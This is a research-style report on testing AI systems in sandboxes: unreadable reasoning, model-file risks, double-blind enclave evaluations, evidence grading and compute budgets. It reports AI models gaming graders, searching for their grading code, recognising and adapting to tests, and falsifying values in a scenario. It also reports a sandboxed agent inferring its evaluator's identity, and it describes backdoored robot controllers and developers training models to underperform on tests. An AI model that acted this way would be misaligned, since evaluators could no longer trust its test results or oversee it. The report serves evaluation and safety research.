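A model with unreadable reasoning gets the same list and calls the same tool. Its reasoning may be unreadable because it works in numbers that are never turned into words, or because its developer hides the words. Hidden reasoning is already common. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) says that ChatGPT users see only summaries, while programs that call a model directly receive an encrypted copy of its raw reasoning. Inspect uses these encrypted copies to carry OpenAI models' reasoning from one turn to the next, according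 to AISI's *Model Providers*.

The tester's program therefore stores part of the model's history but cannot read it. If this model moves the wrong parcel, the tester can see the mistake but has to find the cause by experiment, for example by changing the order of the list and rerunning the task. This takes more runs and gives a less certain answer.

The robot controller needs the most new work. It receives camera images and might send 20 motor commands a second, or 12,000 in ten minutes, while the text models need perhaps a dozen actions in that time. Inspect's interface exchanges chat messages and would suit the controller badly, so the tester would need another program built on the same principle.

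A simulated warehouse can be paused while a text model generates its response, but Singh and colleagues note that a correct action can destabilise a robot if it arrives after its deadline. They add that timings from the computer hosting a simulation do not establish how the robot's own processor will behave, since that processor may slow down or interrupt the controller. The tester therefore needs to use the real device to support any claim about timing, and to log the time of every command.

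The boundary also changes once the commands reach a real robot arm, because a virtual machine won't stop the arm from hitting someone. The emergency stop has to work independently of the controller. Singh and colleagues give an example of one that doesn't, in which a software stop command is stuck in the same blocked queue as the controller's messages.

The text models and the controller could get equal scores with different abilities. The `move` tool finds and lifts the parcel for the text models, so their score mostly measures whether they chose correctly. The controller has to recognise a damaged label in an image that may be blurred, and then grip the parcel. Both have to get parcels into bins, but the adapter determines how much of that work is left for the model, so every result should name the adapter as well as the model.

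### Reasoning, internal activity and effort

OpenAI's monitors depend on the model's chain of thought and internal activity. The observation–action interface provides neither, so someone has to obtain them separately for each model design.

Some models return their full reasoning and others only a summary. AISI's *Reasoning* describes how Inspect puts both into one standard type of entry. This makes the logs easier to read, but a reviewer could easily mistake a summary for the full reasoning. A monitor that works well on full reasoning may also miss a warning sign that a summary left out.

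Inspecting a model's internal activity requires software that can read its layers and access to its weights. Two such tools, TransformerLens and nnterp, appear in AISI's list only among the options for running open models locally. Even with access, a detector trained on one model's activity will generally need retraining for another, because the same pattern of numbers means something different in the other model. A controller that doesn't process text may have no tokens to inspect.

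How well a test elicits a model's abilities also depends on the environment's design. Inspect has a single setting for how much a model should reason, with seven levels from "none" to "max", but the levels have different effects on different models. Mistral's reasoning models have only two levels, so "minimal" and "max" give the same result. GPT-5.6 models treat the setting as an upper limit and may not reason at all on easy prompts. One DeepSeek model currently runs low-effort requests at high effort. By default, Claude Opus 5.5 reasons at medium effort and Kimi K3 at maximum, so comparing them at their defaults would favour Kimi if extra reasoning helps.

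More reasoning doesn't always help, however. In the Shanghai tests, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b scored 26.1% on GAIA, a set of practical assistant tasks, with its reasoning mode on and 33.9% with it off. On competition programming problems, it did better with reasoning on, scoring 17.3% compared with 10.1%. The scaffold was the same throughout. To find the most a model can do, a tester has to try several settings, and possibly several scaffolds. A fixed environment makes those trials easier to compare, but the tester still has to choose which ones to run.

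### Systems made of several models

The function $\pi$ describes everything between an observation and the next action, which may include more than one model. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model, meaning the trained network, from a system, which also includes the application's filters, data and user interface. The system is usually more relevant to a release decision, but its parts can be hard to see from outside.

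Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes background calls to a smaller model. AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes how to run such an agent inside the sandbox while a relay sends its model calls to Inspect. By default, the relay sends the background calls to the main model too, so the tester measures Claude Code's scaffold with one model handling every call, which isn't quite the product customers use. To test that product, someone has to list the models it calls and connect each one. Agents also have to use a format the relay supports. EvalScope's *External Agent Bridge Mode*, which documents a similar arrangement in another testing framework, warns that older versions of OpenAI's Codex agent fail because they use an unsupported format.

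Sometimes a single model name refers to several agents. For xAI's `grok-4.20-multi-agent`, the effort setting controls how many agents work together, so raising it means testing a larger group. Anthropic offers an optional setting that sends requests refused by one Claude model to another. With that setting on, part of a hacking score might come from the second model, and the tester would need to check the log to find out how much.

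Some models can also search the web or run code on the developer's servers, and these tools reach the internet whatever the sandbox's network rules are. AISI's relay keeps these tools off unless the tester turns them on. Otherwise, a model could have internet access during a test that appears to be offline.

The July breach at OpenAI raises a similar question about where the system ends, because each agent's next action could depend on what another had posted on the message board. If one agent leaves a file and another uses it, each log may look harmless on its own. Once agents can communicate, testers should treat them as one system and merge their logs in chronological order. To test a single agent, testers have to close the channel it shares with the others.

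### Model files are untrusted software

The formula treats a model as a function, but another developer's model arrives as a set of files, and loading them can run code. Pickle, a common format for saving data from Python programs, can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. The safetensors format stores a model's weights without such instructions. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* advises treating weights as untrusted code and preferring safetensors. It also recommends checking that the files match the publisher's originals, scanning them, and running the first test in an isolated sandbox with no passwords or sensitive data.

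This advice is especially important with Inspect, because its sandbox confines the model's actions and not the model. AISI points out that blocking the container's network does not restrict Inspect or the model provider. If a tester loads a malicious file in the same process as Inspect, the file's code runs outside the sandbox, probably with access to the logs and the answers. The model needs its own enclosure, connected to Inspect only by a channel for observations and actions. AISI's guide to building a testing organisation similarly treats isolating a test and hosting large open-weight models as separate layers.

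The problem is worse for new architectures. Standard programs for running models support familiar designs, but an unusual design often comes with its developer's own code. A tester has to run that code to test the model, and reviewing it takes time. Using the developer's servers avoids the risk of running the code, but then the tester has to trust that the developer is serving the right model with the right settings.

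The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI evaluator, is looking for suppliers that can quickly host newly released open-weight models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. It also wants their results to be accurate and validated. Otherwise, a tester might blame the model for a fault in how the supplier ran it.

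A file can contain no malicious code and still hold a dangerous model. Singh and colleagues discuss BadVLA, an attack that hides a trigger in a robot controller. The controller performs well on ordinary tasks but behaves differently when it sees a particular object. In the warehouse, such a controller could get perfect scores until somebody put that object on the shelf. Scanning the file for malicious code would not help, because the fault is in the model's weights.

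The simulator may need the same scrutiny. Some newer simulators use a trained network to generate the world the robot sees. Singh and colleagues warn that someone who tampers with that network's weights can corrupt the test without touching the controller.

### Which guarantees can be architecture-agnostic

Testers can offer the same guarantee for every architecture if they can state and check it using only the model's observations and actions. The boundary around the model's actions, the log of those actions, and a score based only on the log and the environment's final state all meet this condition. Stopping the test by cutting off the model's output also meets it, though a moving robot needs a faster stop than a chatbot and may also need to brake. These guarantees assume that the model runs in its own enclosure and has no tools on someone else's servers.

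Testers cannot offer the same guarantee about why a model acted, whether they have drawn out its full ability, or how it will behave in situations they never tried. If two models have the same $\pi$ for every history in the tests but differ when the hidden trigger appears, their test logs will match. Internal inspection might find the difference, but the method would have to suit the particular model, and the testers would need access to its weights.

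The main practical drawback of unreadable reasoning is that a monitor has to wait for the first suspicious action, when it might otherwise have found the plan before the model acted on it. Testers can partly compensate by giving the model fewer tools, requiring approval for more of its actions and varying the tasks more widely, but all three take time, and the first two make the test less like real use. A developer that moves to a model with unreadable reasoning should therefore expect to rebuild part of its monitoring before testing begins, even if every task in the old sandbox runs on the first attempt.

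## Protecting the model's weights and the test questions

Developers rarely give outside testers the weights they would need to inspect a model's internal activity, because weights cost a great deal to produce and are dangerous in the wrong hands. Testers also need to protect their questions. If a tester sends them to the developer's servers, the developer gets a readable copy, and any questions that end up in training data will no longer be much use as a test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no developer that has given an outsider readable weights of a frontier model so that the outsider could keep its questions private.

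### How questions leak into training

Test questions can leak by accident. A developer may store the conversations that pass through its servers and later draw training data from them. Testers usually rely on a contract and the developer's promise not to keep records, called zero-logging. The developer could break both through an ordinary mistake, and the tester would probably never find out.

Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of them. That fraction is Trask and colleagues' own reading. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Xu and colleagues' abstract doesn't give one, and their study concerned mathematical reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2026 that leaked questions inflate scores more as leakage increases and as models get larger.

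In a safety test, the tester sends harmful requests and counts how often the model responds safely. Suppose the model handles a share $q$ of unfamiliar requests safely, a share $c$ of the test has leaked, and training has taught the model to handle every leaked request safely. The measured score is then

$$s = c + (1 - c)\,q$$

With invented figures of $q = 0.80$ and $c = 0.25$, the score is 0.85. Unsafe responses appear to have fallen from 20% to 15%, but the model is no safer with requests it hasn't seen. This could cause a false pass. In a test of dangerous abilities, leaked answers would make the model look more capable than it is and could cause a false hold.

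A developer could also cheat deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a developer that trains its model to underperform on particular test tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. The developer has to know the tasks to do this, so keeping them secret is a direct defence.

A cheaper defence is to replace the questions regularly. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps reserve sets of prompts to rotate into its AILuminate safety test. This needs no special hardware, but somebody has to keep writing new prompts, and a realistic hacking task probably takes far longer to write than a harmful request to a chatbot.

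### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box testers also see some internal activity and can fine-tune the model, while white-box testers can examine and change everything. The paper classes access to a model with reduced safeguards as black-box, but its risks are different enough to list separately.

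| Access | What the tester can find | What theft or tampering it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Obvious dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Someone trains a copycat model on the answers |
| Reduced-safeguard version | A better estimate of the most the model can do | Someone uses the model itself to cause harm |
| Some internal activity, with fine-tuning | Rare or hidden behaviour that queries miss | Someone works out parts of the design, or trains the safeguards away |
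| Weights, or full control over them | Hidden triggers and suppressed abilities, with the best chance of finding them | Someone steals the whole model or plants a hidden trigger in it |

Queries are slow at finding rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A grey-box tester may be able to see the probability $p_i$ that the model assigns to each token of that answer, and can multiply these together:

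$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n$$

One pass through the model then gives the figure directly. The tester has to specify the exact wording, so this doesn't replace ordinary queries, but it makes many estimates more precise for the same effort. It also reveals more about the model. Carlini and colleagues, cited by Charnock and colleagues, used such probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

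Even plain queries carry some risk of model theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to copy OpenAI's models. The paper rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because a tester, or someone who has stolen a tester's login, could alter the model for every later user.

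A developer can allow a thorough white-box inspection without sending out its weights. The tester can work on site, or send instructions through an interface that runs them on the developer's machines.

Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. However, they report that outside testers are often limited to querying the model.

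Apollo Research also wants access to earlier versions of models. According to MINT Research, Apollo expects signs of covert disobedience to appear partway through training and then become undetectable before the final version. Apollo examined checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This was only one scenario, and the tendency increased rather than disappeared, but a tester who saw only the last checkpoint would have missed the increase.

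Outsiders have also obtained models through people who had permission to use them. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The Substack post *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Encrypting the weights would not have stopped the second incident, because the group reportedly used access that Anthropic had granted.

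### What an enclave encrypts

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored on a disk or sent across a network. But a computer has to decrypt the data into working memory to calculate with it, and whoever runs the computer can read it there. So neither the model's developer nor the tester can safely use the other's machine.

Confidential computing protects the model's weights and the test questions by keeping them in an enclave, a protected environment that the processor enforces. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in hardware, where no software, including the cloud company's, can read it, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it saves to disk.

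The software inside still handles the data in readable form, so the tester needs to know what that software is. Attestation is the process of proving it. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short number. Changing one character of the file changes the number, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same one. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. In a simplified form, the measurement after layer $L_i$ is

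$$M_i = H(M_{i-1}, L_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The final measurement $M_n$ therefore depends on every layer. The chip then signs a report:

$$\text{report} = \mathrm{Sign}_k(M_n, r, e)$$

The signing key $k$ comes from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signature. The tester has just chosen the random number $r$, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The enclave created the public key $e$ when it started, and the tester uses it to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

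### What attestation leaves unproven

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular measurement, but not what the software does. To check that, the tester needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file and the same measurement. Even then, the code may contain an unnoticed flaw. Trask and colleagues also warn about software that lets an administrator log in and change the code after the enclave has issued its report.

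The tester still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest layers of software are secret. The privacy guarantee also depends on the manufacturer and the cloud company not working together against the user.

Attestation does not identify the model by default. The weights are loaded after the enclave has started, so a measurement of the software cannot show that they match the model the public will use. The developer could commit to a hash of the weights before the test and then release weights with the same hash.

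A test that uses an enclave also still needs a sandbox, because the enclave stops people outside from seeing in but does not by itself contain the model. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help contain an advanced model, because any change the model made to its own weights or sandbox would alter the hash and halt the machine. This would require repeated measurements during the test, because a measurement taken at the start cannot detect a later change, as their example of the administrator shows. An enclave could make containment harder if it hid the model's activity from the monitors, so the monitors would have to run inside it.

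### How two parties can share one enclave

An enclave normally protects one user from the cloud company, but in a double-blind test it has to protect the developer and the tester from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each checks that the enclave is running that program, then sends in their number.

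Testing a model is harder because the program is also partly secret. The developer's code for running the model may reveal the model's design, and the tester's marking code may reveal what the tester is looking for. The proposed solution is to hide parts of the code but let those parts call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data out, so the tester can approve code it cannot fully read.

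### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, had tried a small version in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had done it with a private model and private questions.

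The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its family and more than a year old. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, ran one test with prompts from AILuminate's reserve set that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

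Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which OpenMined's program PySyft coordinates:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester prepares the prompts and any marking code.
2. One party starts an enclave on a cloud service. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed measurement and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test to practise with.
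5. Each party uploads its real code and secret files.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, with the secret parts hidden, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should receive them.

For the AVERI test, the enclave was a virtual machine in Google's cloud with a single Nvidia H100 processor. The two sides supplied and saw the following:

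| Item | Who supplied it | What Google could see | What AVERI could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Google | Everything | Nothing |
| Code that runs the model | Google | Everything | Only part of it |
| Prompts | MLCommons | Nothing | Everything |
| Model's responses | The model, inside the enclave | Nothing | Everything |
| Findings | AVERI's staff, who marked the responses | A confidential report | Everything |

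The claim that Google saw no prompts or responses comes from the partners' own accounts, including OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The partners published no safety score for Gemini, so the public learned that the method could work but not how the model performed. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's earlier measurements, not from the pilot. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

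Trask and colleagues admit that the pilot also fell short of its design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public functions would have taken too much work, so some of Google's code went into the enclave without inspection or an approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same file, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

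The theory assumes that the cloud company has no reason to act against the tester, but in this test the cloud company, Google, was also the developer from whom AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. The arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, since the prompts never reach Google's ordinary logs. But the tester still relies partly on trusting Google not to make a determined attempt to read them. Using a different cloud company and an independent verification service would reduce that reliance a good deal.

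The method is also not yet ready for the tests that most need a secure sandbox. The largest models need many processors spread over several machines, and the pilot used only one. The pilot asked only for written responses, whereas an agent in a hacking test needs tools and computers to attack, which would have to fit inside the enclave or connect to it without leaking data. The pilot kept the questions secret, but AVERI, the tester, had access only to prompts and responses and could not examine the model's internals.

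### What the RUSI taskforce recommends

Enclaves are one of many controls that Hurel and colleagues propose. They wrote for a RUSI taskforce that drew on 39 experts and held three workshops in late 2025, with support from Google. They want developers and testers to adopt common terms for access, possibly the levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and to agree which level each kind of test needs. They also say testers should request only the access a test requires, and developers should make it hard to extract anything more.

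Most of the controls are standard in computer security. Logins should expire automatically and require more than one proof of identity. Testers should delete sensitive data afterwards, and both sides should agree beforehand how to report a breach or a dangerous discovery. To reduce the risk of weight theft, the taskforce recommends enclaves and environments that prevent files from leaving. It also wants companies to share information about incidents and use it to revise the risk ratings.

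Those ratings are mostly expert judgement so far, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Many of their examples of theft and exposure did not involve outside testers. The simpler controls are cheap enough to adopt anyway.

The taskforce gives much more attention to the developer's secrets than to the tester's. None of its seven risk categories covers test questions leaking into training. It also asks developers to review the pattern of a tester's queries for signs of copying, which could make such leaks more likely if developers read the test questions in those queries. An automatic check inside the enclave that reports only a warning, not the text of the queries, might satisfy both sides.

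### Explaining odd results without seeing everything

Secrecy makes a strange result harder to explain. Suppose a model scores zero on a chemistry test. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused because of a hidden instruction from the developer. The tester's program might have cut off the answers, or the model might have recognised the test and held back. A tester who sees only the score cannot tell which happened. The developer, meanwhile, cannot check a finding or fix a fault without seeing the questions that produced it.

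*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a strict design in which each side learns only the final result. The objection is very hard to answer under that design. In the pilot, which was less strict, AVERI read every response, so it could tell a refusal from a wrong answer or a blank.

A tester can probably receive much more than a score safely, because a model's weights are far larger than its responses. A score out of 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits of information. A thousand responses of 500 words each come to roughly 3 megabytes, while the weights of even a small model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Those responses could carry only a tiny fraction of the weights, though someone could still use the responses to help train a copycat model. The test questions are much easier to leak, since a thousand questions of 50 words fit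 into about 300 kilobytes, so the tester has to be stricter about what goes back to the developer.

The developer can also share information without sharing weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosing the hidden instructions, the tools available to the model and, for deeper tests, the developer's own results. The model's full chain of thought can help testers tell whether it refused a task or couldn't do it. A developer that won't share its results can at least confirm whether they agree with the testers' findings. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones, which was better than nothing, though METR had to trust that statement.

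Questions about the model's internal activity are harder to answer this way. In principle, the tester could write a program to examine that activity, have the developer approve it and run it in the enclave. But investigating an odd result usually means trying one idea after another, and each new program would need another review. Testers often have little time to evaluate a model, so they might manage only a few rounds.

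A practical compromise is for the tester to keep most of the questions secret for the main score and set aside a smaller, similar group to share with the developer if something looks wrong. Both sides can then examine the shared questions in full, and the tester retires them afterwards. If those questions don't reproduce the fault, the tester has to choose between revealing some of the secret ones and leaving the result unexplained.

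## Whether results from a sandbox hold outside it

Suppose no test question leaks, nothing escapes the sandbox, and the tester can explain every score. The agent repairing the online shop corrects the refund calculation in its copy of the code and does not alter the checks. The shop's owner now wants to give it the real code, which handles customers' money. The test showed only that the agent behaved well in the copy, and a closed sandbox may be unable to produce evidence that it will also behave well in the real shop.

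### Six assumptions and the weakest link

Singh and colleagues give a standard form for stating a result: in this sandbox, with these interventions and measurements, the system had a certain property in the scenarios the testers ran. Such a result supports a claim about real use only to the extent that six assumptions justify the inference.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail for the repair agent |
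|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The test reproduces the parts of the world that the claim depends on | The stand-in library server always answers, but the real one sometimes times out |
| Coverage | The testers ran the scenarios that matter | Nobody planted a fault in the code that stores card numbers |
| Observability | The monitors record whatever would explain a failure | The log shows which files the agent changed but not which it read |
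| Containment | The harm possible during the test has a known limit | The copied code still contains a password for the real shop |
| Transfer | There is a reason to expect the same behaviour in the real setting | The agent has never changed code while customers were paying |
| Governance | Suitable people review the record, and it enters the decision | The owner sees the score but not the failed runs |

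Singh and colleagues then divide the evidence more finely, into fifteen dimensions that include timing, network realism and reproducibility. A reviewer grades each dimension as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and counts unclear evidence as Absent. For any claim, some dimensions are necessary, meaning that a failure in one of them would be enough to invalidate the argument. If $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ is the set of necessary dimensions and $e(d)$ is the grade of dimension $d$, the highest grade the claim can receive is

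$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

This is the weakest-link rule. Better evidence on any dimension except the weakest leaves the grade unchanged.

One of their examples is an agent that scores well on WebArena, which provides self-hosted copies of web applications, and ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools. Someone concludes that the agent can safely use people's real accounts. With complete logs and fixed versions of every task, observability and reproducibility are Strong. Adversarial testing is Weak if nobody tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Evidence about consequences is also Weak if the test left out actions that nobody can undo. And no evidence at all shows that permission controls would restrain the agent once it held a real account, so containment is Absent:

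$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min(\text{Strong}, \text{Strong}, \text{Weak}, \text{Weak}, \text{Absent}) = \text{Absent}$$

The results show that the agent completed these tasks with the tools and permissions the sandbox gave it. That is useful to know, but it is not evidence of what the agent would do with access to a real bank account. Running a thousand more tasks in the same sandbox would not change that.

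The owner of a real account could instead change the system, for example by adding a separate program that blocks every payment above £50 until a person approves it. The claim then becomes "the agent is safe behind this guard", and much of the evidence needed is about the guard. Singh and colleagues accept this approach but require the guard to have its own evidence. A guard that relies on the agent's description of a payment would fail whenever that description was wrong.

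The grades are expert judgements, and two reviewers could disagree about which dimensions are necessary. The rule doesn't give a probability of harm, and even a row of Strong grades doesn't prove that a system is safe. The rule is also so strict that few claims about a new agent in real use would be graded above Weak, so a regulator who demanded Strong evidence throughout would approve almost nothing. It is more useful for deciding what to test next, because it identifies the evidence that limits the claim's grade.

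### What isolation takes away

In the account example, the evidence is missing partly because the testers sensibly used the sandbox to keep real accounts out of the agent's reach. Software engineers have the same trouble with ordinary programs. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on testing changes to large online services, notes that isolating a test protects the live service but can make the test less informative.

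A closed sandbox removes live websites, as OpenAI's offline web does, along with any broken pages, changed layouts and hostile content that nobody thought to save. It also removes other people. In November 2026, Anthropic argued in a paper described by Business Standard that tests built on single prompts can miss behaviour that develops over a conversation. A model may handle the first request properly but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. A tester can script such a user, but only with approaches the tester has thought of.

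Long time spans are even harder to reproduce. A sandbox test might last hours, whereas the repair agent could work in the shop for a year, building up notes and permissions as the code changes. Testers can speed up a simulated clock, but then they have to invent a year of plausible events.

Some researchers avoid the problem by testing on live tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes setting an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to submit an iPhone app to Apple's App Store, including all the dialogs and forms. The researchers needed two dry runs to fix faults in the set-up before the real attempt, and they call the cost meaningful for a single evaluation. An app submission can do little harm, but a hacking test of a model with reduced safeguards can do more, as the AI Security Institute found in July when it left the internet connected.

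Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that rebuilding everything an agent might interact with can be practically impossible, but that letting an unreleased model act on live systems may cause the harm the test was supposed to predict.

### Scores at larger budgets

Weak elicitation can also make a sandbox result misleading, for example when a model runs out of tokens halfway through a task.

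In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mainly at the AI Security Institute, measured how much this matters. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than published tests usually allow, and let each model submit answers repeatedly. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether an answer was right and five without.

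| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
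| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain by roughly ten points either way, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Still, if a capability threshold were set at 50% on questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, a model that scored 45% at the usual token limit could easily exceed it with more tokens. Software repairs gained little partly because their usual limit was already generous. HealthBench gained almost nothing even though its usual limit was very small, so more tokens don't help with everything.

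For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused results that the institute had already collected on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. To see whether a model had reached its ceiling, they calculated how fast its score $y$ was still rising at the limit:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{limit}) - y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rose from 60% to 62% over the last doubling, $g$ would be about 6.6. Anything below 1 counted as a plateau, and none of the ten models had reached one. Even at 50 million tokens, the institute had measured only what the models could do with that many tokens, and an attacker who could afford more could expect better results.

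Models also gain more from repeated attempts when they get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. Real attackers can tell whether an attempt has worked, so a hacking test that allows one attempt with no feedback makes a model look safer than it is.

Newer models also made better use of large token budgets than older ones. A limit that was adequate for last year's model may therefore hide much of what its successor can do, even though using the same limit for both seems fair. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against tokens, which would also show how cheaply a less well-funded attacker could get results.

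But more spending does not always improve the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of attack tasks, rose with the budget, but on a set of defensive investigations the most expensive runs did not necessarily score highest. A tester who cannot afford the full range of budgets on every task should probably spend the money on attack tasks.

### What a sandboxed agent learned about its tester

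Everything so far assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would anywhere else. The AI Security Institute wanted to know how much an agent could discover about the test it was in. It placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform, with no outside connection except to the language models that ran it. It then asked the agent to find out how and why someone had deployed it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* lists what it found:

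- the institute's name, which appeared in network settings and certificates;
- the full name of an employee, which the agent inferred from a username left in the container's settings;
- the cloud provider, the hardware and part of the institute's internal set-up;
- the history of the institute's research themes, which it pieced together from more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models.

The agent used this and information it already had about the institute's work to conclude that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The institute removed clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found the same information in other ways.

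The agent was told to investigate, so the experiment shows what a model can learn when it looks, but not how often a model would look without being asked. Some models do look without being asked. Hobbhahn (2025), who runs Apollo Research's tests for covert behaviour, describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* a late checkpoint from an OpenAI training run that regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

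Sandbox builders should therefore use neutral names and keep lists of other projects out of the agent's reach. But the institute points out that an agent can also recognize a test from an unnaturally empty environment. Isolation again conflicts with realism, because an environment with no history, colleagues or internet access is easy to secure but hardly resembles a real workplace.

### How often models notice

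The simplest measurement is to count how often a model's reasoning mentions a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in September 2025 for part of o3's training, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model remarked that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds that the share stayed at zero on capability tests, and that OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment scenarios. The habit seems to have come from training for general skill, in which a model gains by working out what earns the reward.

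The same post covers a wider habit that OpenAI calls metagaming, which is any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. One scenario requires the model to record values that exceed a limit and tests whether it falsifies them. Between the end of this training and the released o3, metagaming in that scenario fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had merely stopped writing down its other reasons.

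Counting remarks therefore gives a minimum. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured the ability more directly by showing 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. Each model answered up to five differently worded questions about a record, and its score $s$ for that record was the share of answers that said "test". Li and colleagues report the result as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half:

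$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{use}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{use}})$$

Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than its predecessors. Question wording that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. Scores also depended on which model had produced the record, and every judge found Claude's records more like real use. Earlier comparisons that ignored these effects may have ranked the models wrongly.

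*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

### Whether noticing changes what they do

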